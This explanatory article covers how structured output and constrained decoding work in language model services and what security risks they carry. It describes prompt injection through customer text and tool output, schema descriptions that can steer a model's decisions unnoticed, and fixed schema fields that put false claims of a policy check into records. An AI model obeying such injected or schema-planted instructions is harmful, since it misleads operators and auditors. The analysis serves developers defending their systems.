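# Security risks of structured output in language model services

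## What are JSON mode and schema enforcement, and why does software depend on them?

Structured output is any feature of a language model service that makes the model's answer follow a machine-readable format. The format is usually JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for data that practically every programming language can read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer such features through their APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Open-source libraries provide them for models people run on their own machines. Developers use structured output to connect models to databases, tools and other models.

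Vendors sell structured output as a way to make software reliable. It matters for security because programs usually use the model's answer without anyone reading it first. Developers can easily mistake a guarantee about an answer's form for one about its content.

### Why free text breaks a program

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The service picks one token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that ends the answer. By default, nothing restricts which token it picks. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of the curly brace, which an unrestricted model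 can produce anywhere, even where it makes the JSON invalid.

A program can fail on small formatting errors that a human reader would barely notice. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort support messages, and its sorting program needs a category and a priority for each one. A customer writes that she has paid twice for one order. If the model replies, "This looks like a billing problem, and a fairly urgent one," a colleague would understand, but the program has no field to look up. If the developer asks for JSON instead, the model may put a friendly sentence in front of it, or give the priority as "urgent" when the queue only has "high". The program then either crashes or, probably worse, puts the ticket in a default queue without reporting an error.

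Even with careful prompting, developers run into invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, counted such failures in five small open models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 14 tasks. Without format enforcement, the models gave valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks (78.6% to 100%). On a task about receipts, two models returned the price as text, "4.98" or "$4.98", where the program needed the number 4.98. The kinds of failure match those Anthropic lists, but the failure rate for a large commercial model can't be estimated from 14 hand-made tasks and very small models.

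### A schema for a support ticket

A JSON object sits in curly braces and pairs field names with values. JSON Schema is a standard language for stating which fields, types and values a JSON document may have. A schema for the support program could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["billing", "delivery", "technical", "other"]
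    },
    "priority": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["low", "normal", "high"]
    },
    "summary": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One sentence for the support staff"
    }
  },
  "required": ["category", "priority", "summary"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* defines `properties` as a map from each field name to its type, `required` as the list of fields the model must include, and `additionalProperties` as a setting that, when false, excludes any field the schema does not declare. A "string" is a piece of text. `category` and `priority` are enumerated fields, or enums, whose values must come from a fixed list in the schema. `summary` accepts any text.

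For the customer who paid twice, this answer would be valid, meaning that it satisfies the schema:

```json
{"category": "billing", "priority": "high", "summary": "Customer paid twice for one order."}
```

Change "high" to "urgent" and the answer becomes invalid. Change "billing" to "technical" and it stays valid, although it is now wrong.

### Four levels of control

Developers can ask for a format in four ways, and the promise grows stronger down the table.

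| Level | What the developer does | What the service promises | What the ticket program can still receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | Describes the format in the instructions | Nothing | Prose, broken JSON, missing fields |
| JSON mode | Switches on a setting | Syntactically valid JSON of no particular shape | A field `urgency` in place of `priority` |
| Schema enforcement | Sends a schema with the request | JSON that matches the schema | A category from the list that does not fit the message |
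| Strict tool use | Marks a tool's definition as strict | Arguments that match the tool's schema | A well-formed call that nobody wanted |

Asking for JSON in the prompt works most of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 documentation, quoted in Mazur's *Experimenting with GPT-4 Turbo's JSON mode* (2023), that the result occasionally fails to parse, meaning a program cannot read it as JSON. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, wrote in his notes from a 2024 talk that developers end up begging for "Just the JSON please!" *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting on almost 10,000 schemas, mostly from real software. A small Llama model given an instruction and two examples did acceptably on easy and medium schemas and much worse on hard ones, and prompting alone was the least reliable method tested. A stronger model does better but still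 makes errors. OpenAI trained one of its GPT-4o models specifically to follow complicated schemas, and it reached 93% on an internal benchmark, which OpenAI judged still too low for robust applications.

JSON mode guarantees that the output parses but, according to OpenAI's current guide, not that it matches a particular schema. The developer must still ask for JSON somewhere in the conversation, because otherwise the model may produce blank space, which is legal in JSON, until it hits the limit on answer length. OpenAI's API now rejects a JSON mode request in which the word "JSON" never appears. It is less clear how firm the guarantee was in the early days. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, wrote that the older modes usually returned valid JSON but that there was always a chance of failure. Some of those failures may have been answers that hit the length limit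 before the closing brace, an edge case that OpenAI still tells developers to handle.

Schema enforcement makes the model's answer follow a schema sent with the request. OpenAI calls this feature Structured Outputs, and Anthropic calls it JSON outputs. Before the model picks each token, the service rules out every token that would break the schema. An answer may still not match the schema if the model refuses the request on safety grounds or the answer reaches the length limit. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalization of enumerated values, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing them.

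Strict tool use applies the same enforcement to tools. A tool is a function in the developer's own software, such as a flight search. The developer gives the model the tool's name, its purpose and a schema for its arguments. The model writes out a call, and the developer's program runs it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without the strict setting, the model might supply "two" or "2" as text, which breaks the function. With it, the argument is always the number 2. Anthropic also guarantees that the call names a tool available to the model. Developers can also use a tool definition just to structure an answer. Willison describes defining a function that he never intended to run, to get data back in the shape he wanted.

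Developers have to turn on strict tool use themselves. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, gave several reasons for leaving it off by default. The first request with a new schema is slow, and some schemas use features that the service does not support. He also warned that failures under enforcement are rarer but worse, because a model that goes wrong can keep printing technically valid output without ever closing the object, while the developer waits and pays for all of it. He still recommended the strict setting in 99% of cases. Anthropic limits a request to 20 strict tools and suggests reserving the setting for tools where a schema violation would cause real problems. An agent can therefore have both strict and ordinary tools, so anyone assessing it has to check each tool's definition to know which arguments are guaranteed to match the schema.

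### How the features arrived

OpenAI took the first step on June 13, 2023, with function calling, its name for tool use. Developers could now describe functions in JSON Schema to models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to respond with matching JSON (OpenAI, *Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). OpenAI relied on this training and did not enforce the schema. It announced JSON mode on November 6, 2023, in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023).

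Programmers who ran open-weight models had stronger guarantees by then, because they could control how the software picked each token. Tools such as jsonformer and the grammar module of llama.cpp used this control to allow only tokens that fit the schema. Geng and colleagues date the libraries Guidance and Outlines to 2023 as well, and XGrammar to 2024. OpenAI credited several of these projects when it launched Structured Outputs on August 6, 2024.

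When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, the new GPT-4o model using it scored 100% on the company's own evaluation of complex schemas, while gpt-4-0613, a model from the previous year, scored under 40%. Training alone brought the new model to 93%, and enforcement added the last seven points. Those points matter to a program that handles thousands of requests a day, because a 7% failure rate would give it many invalid outputs. The evaluation measures only whether the output matches the schema, so a model can score 100% and still return wrong values.

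On November 5, 2025, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that JSON Schema support now covered all actively supported Gemini models. The Gemini API already accepted schemas in Google's own format, modeled on the OpenAPI 3.0 standard. On November 14, Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic made the feature generally available on February 4, 2026, and its documentation now lists it for all models on the Claude API.

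Organizations that host their own models get much the same enforcement from their serving software, the programs that run a model and answer requests. According to the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), vLLM builds on Outlines and XGrammar, TensorRT-LLM includes XGrammar, and SGLang supports JSON constraints. In Chavan's test, either Outlines or XGrammar brought all five small models to 100% valid output. But Geng and colleagues found in January 2025 that the best enforcement engine supported twice as many real-world schemas as the worst. The commercial services handled the fewest schemas, but their output very rarely violated the ones they accepted, which the researchers attributed to a cautious choice of features. Google, at least, has since widened its support.

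### Three uses, and what rides on them

Data extraction turns unstructured text into records. Anthropic's example extracts an invoice's number, date, total and line items, and OpenAI's turns meeting notes into tasks with owners and due dates. The records typically go into a database or spreadsheet, where a total that arrives as text will not sum correctly.

In classification, the program acts on a label, as when the support ticket's `category` decides which team sees the message. Google's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, gives an example from content moderation, in which the model reads a message and returns either a type of spam from a list (phishing, scam, unsolicited promotion, other) or a summary with a yes-or-no field for whether the content is safe for all audiences. A model in this role can serve as a guard model, a separate classifier or language model that checks inputs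 or outputs for harmful content. Structured output is therefore used in a system's defenses as well as in the parts they protect, and when a guard model misjudges a message, its output will still fit the schema.

Agents depend most heavily on the format. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps and calls tools along the way. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2023, a request to email a friend about coffee becomes a call to an email function with a recipient and a body. OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes a tool that queries a database, with an enumerated field for the table name and `orders` as the only permitted value. This schema limits which data the model can request as well as the format of the request, so a developer could reasonably treat it as an access rule. But it allows any text as the column name in a filter condition, so the code behind the tool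 still has to check that name.

Google points out that agents also pass their output directly to other agents as input, with no translation layer, and Anthropic warns that a single formatting error can set off a cascade of failures. Anthropic advertises that enforcement simplifies the codebase by removing the need for failover logic and complex error handling. OpenAI likewise tells developers that they no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. This advice is sound for formatting, but some of the code that developers delete because of it might also have caught answers that were strange in other ways.

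A strange answer can come from prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. OpenAI raised the problem in the post that introduced function calling, citing a proof-of-concept exploit in which data from a tool's output led the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something. For the support program, the untrusted source is the customer. If a customer ends a routine question with a note that the system must file it as high priority, the model may well return `"priority": "high"`. That value is on the list, so the answer matches the schema even though the question was routine.

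## How does a service make a model follow a schema?

Constrained decoding rules out every token that would break the schema before the next token is chosen. A separate program, the grammar engine, does most of this work outside the model. It turns the schema into rules and works out, after every token, which tokens may come next. The model computes its probabilities from the prompt and the text so far, exactly as it does without a schema. In Geng and colleagues' basic algorithm, the engine's results never enter the model's input. The model has no advance information about the format unless the prompt also describes the schema.

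### From schema to grammar

OpenAI starts by converting the JSON Schema into a context-free grammar. A grammar here is the set of formal rules, compiled from a schema, that defines which texts are allowed. "Context-free" means that each rule replaces one symbol with characters and further symbols, whatever stands around it. For the support ticket in the previous section, the rules would look roughly like this:

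```
ticket   → { "category": category, "priority": priority, "summary": text }
category → "billing" | "delivery" | "technical" | "other"
priority → "low" | "normal" | "high"
text     → any characters inside quotation marks
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. A text is valid if it can be built by starting from `ticket` and replacing symbols until only characters remain. These rules cannot produce a ticket with the priority "urgent".

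Larger schemas need a few more kinds of rule. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, one field after another. A list of variable length becomes a rule that refers to itself, and a choice between several shapes becomes a set of alternatives. Some parts of JSON Schema are not converted at all. None of the six engines that Geng and colleagues compared supported `uniqueItems`, which forbids repeats in a list, or `multipleOf`, which requires a number to be a multiple of a given value, such as 12. A developer who writes such a rule has to find out whether the engine rejects the schema or ignores the rule without warning.

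### Why nested JSON needs a stack

The engine next turns the grammar into an automaton, a machine that reads text piece by piece and tracks its position in the rules. The simplest kind, the finite-state machine, has a fixed number of states and no other memory. That is enough for the ticket, which has a manageable number of positions, such as "inside the priority value, after `hi`".

Nested data is harder, as in OpenAI's example of a schema for web page elements, where each element has a list of children that are also elements. If the model nests ten elements, it must then close ten lists and ten objects in the reverse of the order it opened them. A finite-state machine can track open brackets only to a fixed depth. A pushdown automaton removes this limit by adding a stack. It adds an entry to the stack when a bracket opens and removes the top entry when that bracket closes, so the top entry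 always identifies the bracket that must close next.

Most schemas in use can probably do without the stack. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) drew 100 schemas from JSONSchemaBench and tried to write each as a regular expression, which has the same power as a finite-state machine. Ten could not be written that way, for reasons such as nested objects. The sample took equal numbers from the easy and the hard collections, though, so the share in a given company's traffic could be quite different. Outlines, one of the open-source libraries from 2023, converted schemas to regular expressions in the version Geng and colleagues tested.

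### From automaton to token mask

At each step the engine uses the automaton to compute a token mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary 1 if the grammar permits it next and 0 if not. In OpenAI's example, the schema has a single field, `value`. An opening brace is valid at the start but not after the model has written `{"val`. In the ticket, after `"priority": "`, the mask permits `high`, `h` and `hi`, because each begins an allowed value, and excludes `urgent`.

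An engine has to do this quickly for a very large number of tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary has up to 128,000, according to MLC's *Achieving Efficient Flexible Portable Structured Generation with XGrammar* (2024). The engine can't prepare all the masks in advance, because a stack can hold infinitely many different contents. XGrammar instead records beforehand, for each position in the grammar, which tokens always fit, which never fit and which depend on the surrounding context, according to *XGrammar-2* by Li, Dong and colleagues (2026). Only the last group still needs checking while the model is writing.

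Token boundaries cause much of the remaining trouble, because a model's tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar. In *GRID*, Arjmandi (2026) gives the example of the database keyword SELECT, which may arrive as `sel` followed by `ect`. Accepting only whole keywords would block legal text, so an engine has to track incomplete words. A token can also run past the end of a unit. Many vocabularies have a token such as `"}`, which closes both a text value and the object around it. In the ticket, that token is legal at the end of `summary` but illegal at the end of `category`, where two required fields are still missing. Arjmandi shows that an engine can't judge such tokens from the current word alone. His engine, GRID, checks them against the stack at every step and never reuses an earlier result.

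These boundaries can also change what the model writes. The same characters can often be split into tokens in several ways, and a careless mask may force the model into a split that was rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this misalignment can lower accuracy significantly. Geng and colleagues describe a related problem with a made-up example. A model is about to answer 89,000, but the format forbids the comma, so the model writes 890000, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

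### Applying the mask

The model's raw output is a score for every token, a logit. The service sets the score of each excluded token to minus infinity and converts the scores into probabilities, which leaves the excluded tokens with a probability of exactly zero. The result is the same as this formula:

p'(t) = p(t)m(t) / Σ p(u)m(u)

Here p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t, and m(t) is the mask's entry for that token, either 1 or 0. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Dividing by this sum, called renormalization, scales up the remaining tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 100% again. The service then samples a token from p', adds it to the text, updates the automaton and repeats the process for the next token.

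The engine has to exclude illegal tokens completely. Arjmandi points out that if it only lowered their scores, each would still have some chance of being chosen at every step, and the output would no longer be guaranteed to follow the schema. A strict engine also blocks the special token that ends the answer until the text is complete. This stops a model from ending early but doesn't make it finish, which explains the endless answers that Ted Sanders of OpenAI warned about.

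Renormalization keeps the ratios between the probabilities of permitted tokens but discards how much probability the model gave to forbidden ones. Suppose a company uses a model to decide on refund requests, each possible answer is a single token, and one request arrives without a receipt. Without a schema, the model gives 90% to "cannot tell", 6% to "approve" and 4% to "reject". If the schema has an enumerated field that allows only the last two, which add up to 10%, "approve" becomes 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%, and "reject" becomes 0.04 / 0.10, or 40%.

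The company's program now receives "approve" in six cases out of ten. If the service always takes the most likely token, as many developers prefer for this sort of task, the program receives it every time. An approval that the model gave a 6% probability looks the same as one it gave a high probability. Adding "cannot tell" to the list would have left all three probabilities unchanged.

### When masking and conditioning disagree

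In the refund example, the mask preserved the relative probabilities of the two permitted answers, but it can fail to do so over several steps. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. If the model then writes freely, it produces a valid text only 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask permits both and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

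| First choice | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | With masking | Among valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | about 15% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | about 85% |

If the model wrote 1,000 drafts without a mask, about 900 would begin with A, and 9 of those would be valid. About 100 would begin with B, and 50 of those would be valid. Discarding the invalid drafts would leave 59, of which 9, or about 15%, begin with A. The remaining drafts follow the model's distribution conditioned on validity. With a mask, 900 of the 1,000 answers begin with A, and the mask then forces each of them to continue in a way the model would almost never have chosen.

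*AdapTrack* (2025) states that a constraint should ideally leave the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid answers unchanged. Masking preserves this ratio between valid tokens at a single step but can change it between whole answers. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to masking's commitment to an opening even when the most likely continuations are all errors. Masking then produces texts to which the model assigned a low probability far more often than it should.

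A service could fix this by discarding invalid answers until the model produces a valid one, as the imaginary reader of drafts did. In this example, that takes about 17 drafts per answer. A long answer with a strict schema could take more drafts than any service would pay for.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and worked out an exact solution. At each step, the service would have to weight a token's probability p(t) by c(t), the chance that the model would end up with a valid text if it wrote freely after that token. They call c(t) the expected future grammaticality. In the example above, c is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. Masking treats every c above zero as 1. Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a real language model.

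The researchers also showed the effect in an actual model, the open-weight Mixtral. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. With the grammar in place, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model chose 0 or 1 as the first digit with about equal probability, and after a 0 the only legal string was 00000, which breaks the instruction. The grammar is artificial and was designed to cause this failure, but an ordinary schema with a choice between two shapes could cause a similar one.

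Their remedy, ASAp, starts as plain masking and learns from its own samples. After each answer, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimate of c for the openings it has tried. With enough samples, the results converge on the correct distribution. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which proposes a different sampling method, notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

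*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and much faster method, SHIM. It collects 1,000 unconstrained answers for a grammar and trains a very small model on them. This model uses the parser's current position and the candidate token to predict whether the text will turn out valid, and the prediction replaces c during generation. The paper tests SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 small grammars for formulas. On 12 of them, a simple version came at least as close to the correct distribution as masking did, at about the same speed. The same version did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the other. By comparison, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single query with the full database grammar.

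SHIM needs new training for each grammar and each model, so it suits a company that sends the same schema a million times a day better than a public service that constantly receives unfamiliar schemas. *GrammarRL* (2026) builds the correction into the model by training it with the mask on and rewarding good complete answers. Arjmandi leaves such corrections out of his engine by default and states that it does not reproduce the conditioned distribution. OpenAI's description of Structured Outputs covers masking but not correction. For now, anyone assessing a service should assume that it samples from the masked distribution.

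It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary accuracy. When Geng and colleagues gave a Llama model three reasoning tasks, it did at least as well with every engine they tried as it did without enforcement. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) likewise found that, for answers meant to match a schema, a grammar built from the schema worked better than a general JSON grammar, which worked better than no grammar. Weaker models seem to get most of the benefit. On Arjmandi's database questions, masking added 13 percentage points for a model with half a billion parameters and about one point for a model with 7 billion. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found the same tendency in programming tasks when the constraint fits the target language.

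All of these tasks have a correct answer that the format allows. Geng and colleagues' schema also included a free-text field where the model could reason before answering. None of these accuracy figures apply to the refund request, because its schema had no place for the answer the model favored.

### What JSONSchemaBench measured

The theory describes an ideal engine, and actual engines differ a good deal. JSONSchemaBench is the broadest published comparison discussed here. Its 9,558 schemas come from working software, including public code on GitHub, function definitions for tool use, and configuration files for Kubernetes (a system for running server software). Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the services of OpenAI and Google on eight of its ten schema collections, leaving out the easiest and the hardest. They counted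 a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's single answer matched it.

| Engine | Function definitions | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini (Google) | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

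The open engines all ran the same small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The low figures for OpenAI and Google come mostly from schemas that the services rejected at the start. On the GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields, OpenAI accepted 30% and produced a matching answer for nearly all of those. Outlines did worse on large schemas than no enforcement, mainly because it ran out of time. The limits were 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for generating, and some common schema features took Outlines up to ten minutes.

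Speed varied just as widely. On the function definitions, the model took 15 milliseconds per token without enforcement, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and only 6 with Guidance. Enforcement can save time because a schema often allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, and Guidance fills in that text without running the model. Outlines also took 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a typical schema, while Guidance and llama.cpp took less than a tenth of a second.

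In a separate test that matters more for security, the researchers used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid documents, and fed the documents to the open engines token by token. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid document and under-constrained if it lets an invalid one through. XGrammar let at least one invalid document through in 38 of the suite's categories, and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in only three. XGrammar thus tended to accept a schema but enforce only part of it, which a developer is unlikely to notice as long as the model's output follows the full schema.

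Guidance came first in most of the comparisons. Five of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which released Guidance, and the benchmark is hosted in the Guidance project's code repository. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, because the researchers published their test code. The results are also limited to software from late 2024.

### Engines in 2026

Since then, engine developers have focused on agents. An agent may have hundreds of tools, the set can change with every request, and the model mixes ordinary prose with tool calls. Li and colleagues built XGrammar-2 for this situation. The engine lets the model write freely until it generates a marker that opens a tool call, then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call is complete. In this setup, strict tool use constrains the arguments but not the surrounding prose.

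On a set of tool-calling conversations, XGrammar-2 compiled its grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the older XGrammar. In a complete serving system, it stayed within 6% of the speed of unconstrained generation. When the researchers tried llguidance, the engine inside Guidance, in the same system, one small model returned empty outputs and Llama 3.1 8B drifted from English into other languages. They don't establish the cause, and they were testing a competitor's engine, but the results suggest that an engine can change much more than the format of a model's output.

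Arjmandi timed four engines in July 2026 on a grammar for database queries, using a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens. GRID needed 6.7 microseconds for a typical mask, llguidance 14.9, Outlines 62 and XGrammar 589. All of these are small next to the 15 milliseconds that a mid-sized model takes per token. But the slowest 1% of masks took at least 16 milliseconds with GRID and 32 with XGrammar, and only about 1 with llguidance. Li and colleagues had measured an older version of llguidance at 250 to more than 1,000 microseconds per token on tool calls. These figures evidently depend on the grammar and the release as much as on the engine's design.

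The company .txt compared its own engine, dotjson, with llguidance and XGrammar on 5,047 of the JSONSchemaBench schemas, checking whether each engine allowed invalid tokens or blocked valid ones. It considers wrongly blocked tokens harder to detect. A validator can catch invalid output afterwards, but when an engine blocks a valid token, the output still matches the schema and the only symptom is a somewhat worse answer.

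Guidance, XGrammar-2 and GRID each did best on most measures in a test conducted by people connected with it. A buyer would do better to test the candidates on its own schemas.

### Training, mask and what services disclose

Training and masking together produce a structured answer. The mask guarantees the answer's form, as long as the engine is correct. The model's training determines which of the permitted tokens are likely, and therefore the choice of category, the number in a price field and every word of a summary. OpenAI used both training and masking for Structured Outputs.

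Training and masking also affect each other. If a well-trained model already puts 99% of its probability on permitted tokens, renormalization barely changes anything. If it puts only 10% there, as in the refund example, the mask removes the other 90%. Good training can also hide flaws in the engine. Geng and colleagues observe that an under-constrained engine in effect leaves the missing rules to the model, which may follow them anyway. A service can therefore pass a test with ordinary inputs and still have a gap that appears only when an unusual or hostile input leads the model to break those rules.

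It is hard to tell the two apart from outside, because a tester needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before the mask is applied. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's did not provide these, which also kept outsiders from adding their own grammar. The token-by-token test for under-constrained engines likewise covered only the four open engines.

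Commercial services disclose little about their designs. OpenAI's 2024 announcement explains the grammar, the mask and the caching of compiled schemas, but it doesn't identify the engine or explain how a model under a mask can still refuse a request. In JSONSchemaBench, Geng and colleagues had to list the version of OpenAI's engine as unknown. Some information has come from suppliers instead. The Guidance project states that OpenAI had switched to llguidance by May 2025, and that the change increased the range of supported schemas. If so, the OpenAI figures in JSONSchemaBench describe an engine that the company no longer uses. A customer who tested the service before the switch would have had to test it again to learn what had changed.

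## What can a schema carry besides structure, and who writes it?

A schema contains ordinary text as well as rules about types and fields. The model reads some of this text as guidance and has to copy some of it word for word into its answer. In many systems, someone other than the developer writes this text and can therefore influence what the model does and put sentences into its answer that it would not otherwise have produced.

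### Where the text sits

Suppose the company that uses a model to decide on refund requests now stores each decision as a record, with this schema:

```json
{
  "title": "Refund record",
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{6}$"
    },
    "review_note": {
      "type": "string",
      "const": "Record checked against refund policy."
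    },
    "decision": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["approve", "reject", "cannot tell"],
      "description": "Choose 'cannot tell' if the receipt is missing",
      "default": "cannot tell"
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "review_note", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The grammar contains the name of every required property, such as `decision`, so the model has to write it exactly. An `enum` lets the model choose from a list of values, while `const` permits only one. A `pattern` is a regular expression that the field's text must match. The one above accepts `ORD-` followed by six digits, so the model chooses the digits but has to write `ORD-`. In a similar example in OpenAI's guide, every username must start with an @ sign. A pattern that consists only of fixed characters has the same effect as `const`.

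`title` and `description` explain a field to the reader and don't affect which answers are valid. `default` suggests a value, but an answer without that value is still valid. Anthropic recommends making a field required if it has a sensible default, and letting the model write the default itself.

| Part of the schema | Can the model read it before answering? | Does the model have to write it? |
|---|---|---|
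| Property name | Yes | Yes, word for word, if the field is required |
| `const` value | Yes | Yes, word for word |
| `enum` values | Yes | One of them, which the model picks |
| `pattern` | Yes | Only the fixed characters |
| `title` and `description` | Yes | No |
| `default` | Yes | No, but the model may copy it |

The middle column applies only if the service shows the schema to the model, and vendors differ on this. A tool definition adds a name and a description for the whole tool, and the model writes that name each time it calls the tool.

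A schema can hold a lot of text. OpenAI limits property names, enum values, const values and the names of reusable definitions to 120,000 characters in total, roughly 20,000 English words, and does not count titles and descriptions toward this limit. A schema may have up to 1,000 enum values. If a single field has more than 250 text values, their combined length is limited to 15,000 characters. A list of 251 values can therefore average almost 60 characters per value, enough for a short sentence.

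### How the text reaches the model

Constrained decoding gives the model no advance information about the format, so vendors describe the format separately. Anthropic states that Claude automatically receives an additional system prompt explaining the expected output format. A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and normally contains the developer's rules.

Anthropic's documentation does not give the wording of this added prompt, but the way its software libraries work suggests that the model receives field descriptions. The API cannot enforce some rules, such as a minimum of 100 for a number, so most of the libraries remove such a rule from the schema and write `{minimum: 100}` into the field's description. That would serve no purpose if the model did not receive the description.

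For the best output, OpenAI's guide advises developers to name keys clearly and give important ones clear titles and descriptions. This advice implies that all of this text reaches the model, although the guide doesn't explain how.

A description can also change the model's behavior without changing the grammar. Anthropic keeps using a compiled grammar when only a `name` or `description` has changed. A team that reviews a schema only when its structure changes would miss a new description containing an instruction to approve every refund.

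The model also reads what it has already written, so a property name or fixed value that the engine forces into the answer becomes context for everything after it, even if the service never shows the model the schema. OpenAI's service writes fields in the schema's order. Anthropic's does too, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. The schema's author therefore decides what the model will have written before it reaches a given field.

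### An experiment with field names

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) measured how much a field's name can change an answer. Seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and returned JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field was named either `steps`, which is neutral, or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

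Le put the long name in the prompt's description of the schema, in the schema that the engine enforced, in both, or in neither. Le kept the fields, their order and the engine (XGrammar) the same. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Neutral name | Long name in the prompt | Long name enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27% | 84.15% | 89.08% | 88.10% |
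| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38% | 77.03% | 69.83% | 76.72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50% | 63.46% | 48.45% | 68.46% |

Changing only the enforced name had a statistically clear effect on all seven models. Five improved and two got worse. On a second problem set, Math500, the effect was statistically clear for only two models, and both got worse, one by almost 18 percentage points.

The case with the enforced name alone is somewhat artificial, because the prompt described one field name and the engine forced the model to write another. That mismatch may have confused some of the models. A commercial service would presumably use the same schema in both places. When the long name appeared in both, six of the seven models did better on GSM8K than with the neutral name.

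The direction of the effect is hard to predict. The enforced name first raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by about 6 points, but lowered it by about 13 when Le repeated the tests with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A schema author can therefore use a field name to affect the answers, but cannot reliably steer them that way. Le tested only small models on mathematics, using a schema with two fields, and lists descriptions and enum values among the factors that still need testing.

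### Whose words are in the answer?

For one refund request, the company's program might receive this record:

```json
{"order_id": "ORD-204817", "review_note": "Record checked against refund policy.", "decision": "approve"}
```

The note is in the record because the schema permits no other text in that field. Nobody gave the model the refund policy, and no program compared the request with it. The mask forces the note into the answer no matter how low its probability under the model, and an engine like Guidance can add it without running the model.

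The note is still part of the model's answer, and nothing in the JSON distinguishes it from text the model composed. An employee who reads the record a month later will probably think the model is reporting a check it carried out. Another model that receives the record as input has no better way to tell who wrote the note. The schema author wrote it, but a reader can learn that only from the schema sent with the request.

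A log that contains only the answers is therefore incomplete. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with tools, where an inaccurate, malicious or outdated schema can make the audit trail misrepresent what happened. It recommends tying each tool to a version, a hash of its schema and the registry it came from. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes. The hash is useful here only if it covers the schema's descriptions as well as its structure.

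The schema author and the model each determine part of the content of most fields. A choice among n permitted values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. The `category` field in the support ticket has four permitted values, so the model contributes at most 2 bits. A `const` field has only one, so the model contributes zero bits. The model determines almost all of the free text in `summary`.

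An enum can mislead less obviously than a fixed value. Suppose `review_note` allowed only "Checked against policy" and "Checked against policy, exception applied". The model could choose between them, but either choice would still record a check that never took place. Adding "Not checked" would at least make a true answer possible.
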